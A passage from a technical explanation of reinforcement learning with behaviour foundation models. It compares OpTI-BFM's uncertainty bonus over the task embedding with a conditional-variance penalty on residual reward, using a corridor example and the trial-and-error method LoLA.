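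The bonus and the penalty also concern different parts of the reward. The confidence ellipsoid describes uncertainty about $z$, which decreases with more labels. Ollivier's conditional variance describes uncertainty about the residual reward, which exploration with OpTI-BFM does not reduce because the agent interprets every reward it sees as a weighted sum of the features.

If the corridor has a reward of 2 in state 4, no single embedding makes the agent stop there, however often it has collected the reward, because every policy that the position feature offers heads for one end. Alternating between a positive and a negative $z$ would let the agent step back and forth between states 4 and 5 and earn 9.5 instead of 1.8. Bagot and colleagues mention this possibility but exclude it from their objective, because choosing the embedding separately for each state would mean training a new agent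 for the task.

An agent could also learn about the residual reward by comparing the total returns of the policies it tries. LoLA, an earlier method, works roughly this way. It searches for $z$ by trial and error and does not assume that rewards are linear in the features. In tests by Rupf and colleagues, it improved more slowly than OpTI-BFM.

An agent that receives feedback but must avoid large losses could combine the two approaches, with a bonus for uncertainty about $z$ and a penalty on the conditional variance. It would then explore where observations improve its estimate of $z$ and avoid policies whose return depends heavily on rewards that its features cannot represent. Rupf and colleagues do not test such a rule, which would need an accurate estimate of the occupancy density for every candidate policy.
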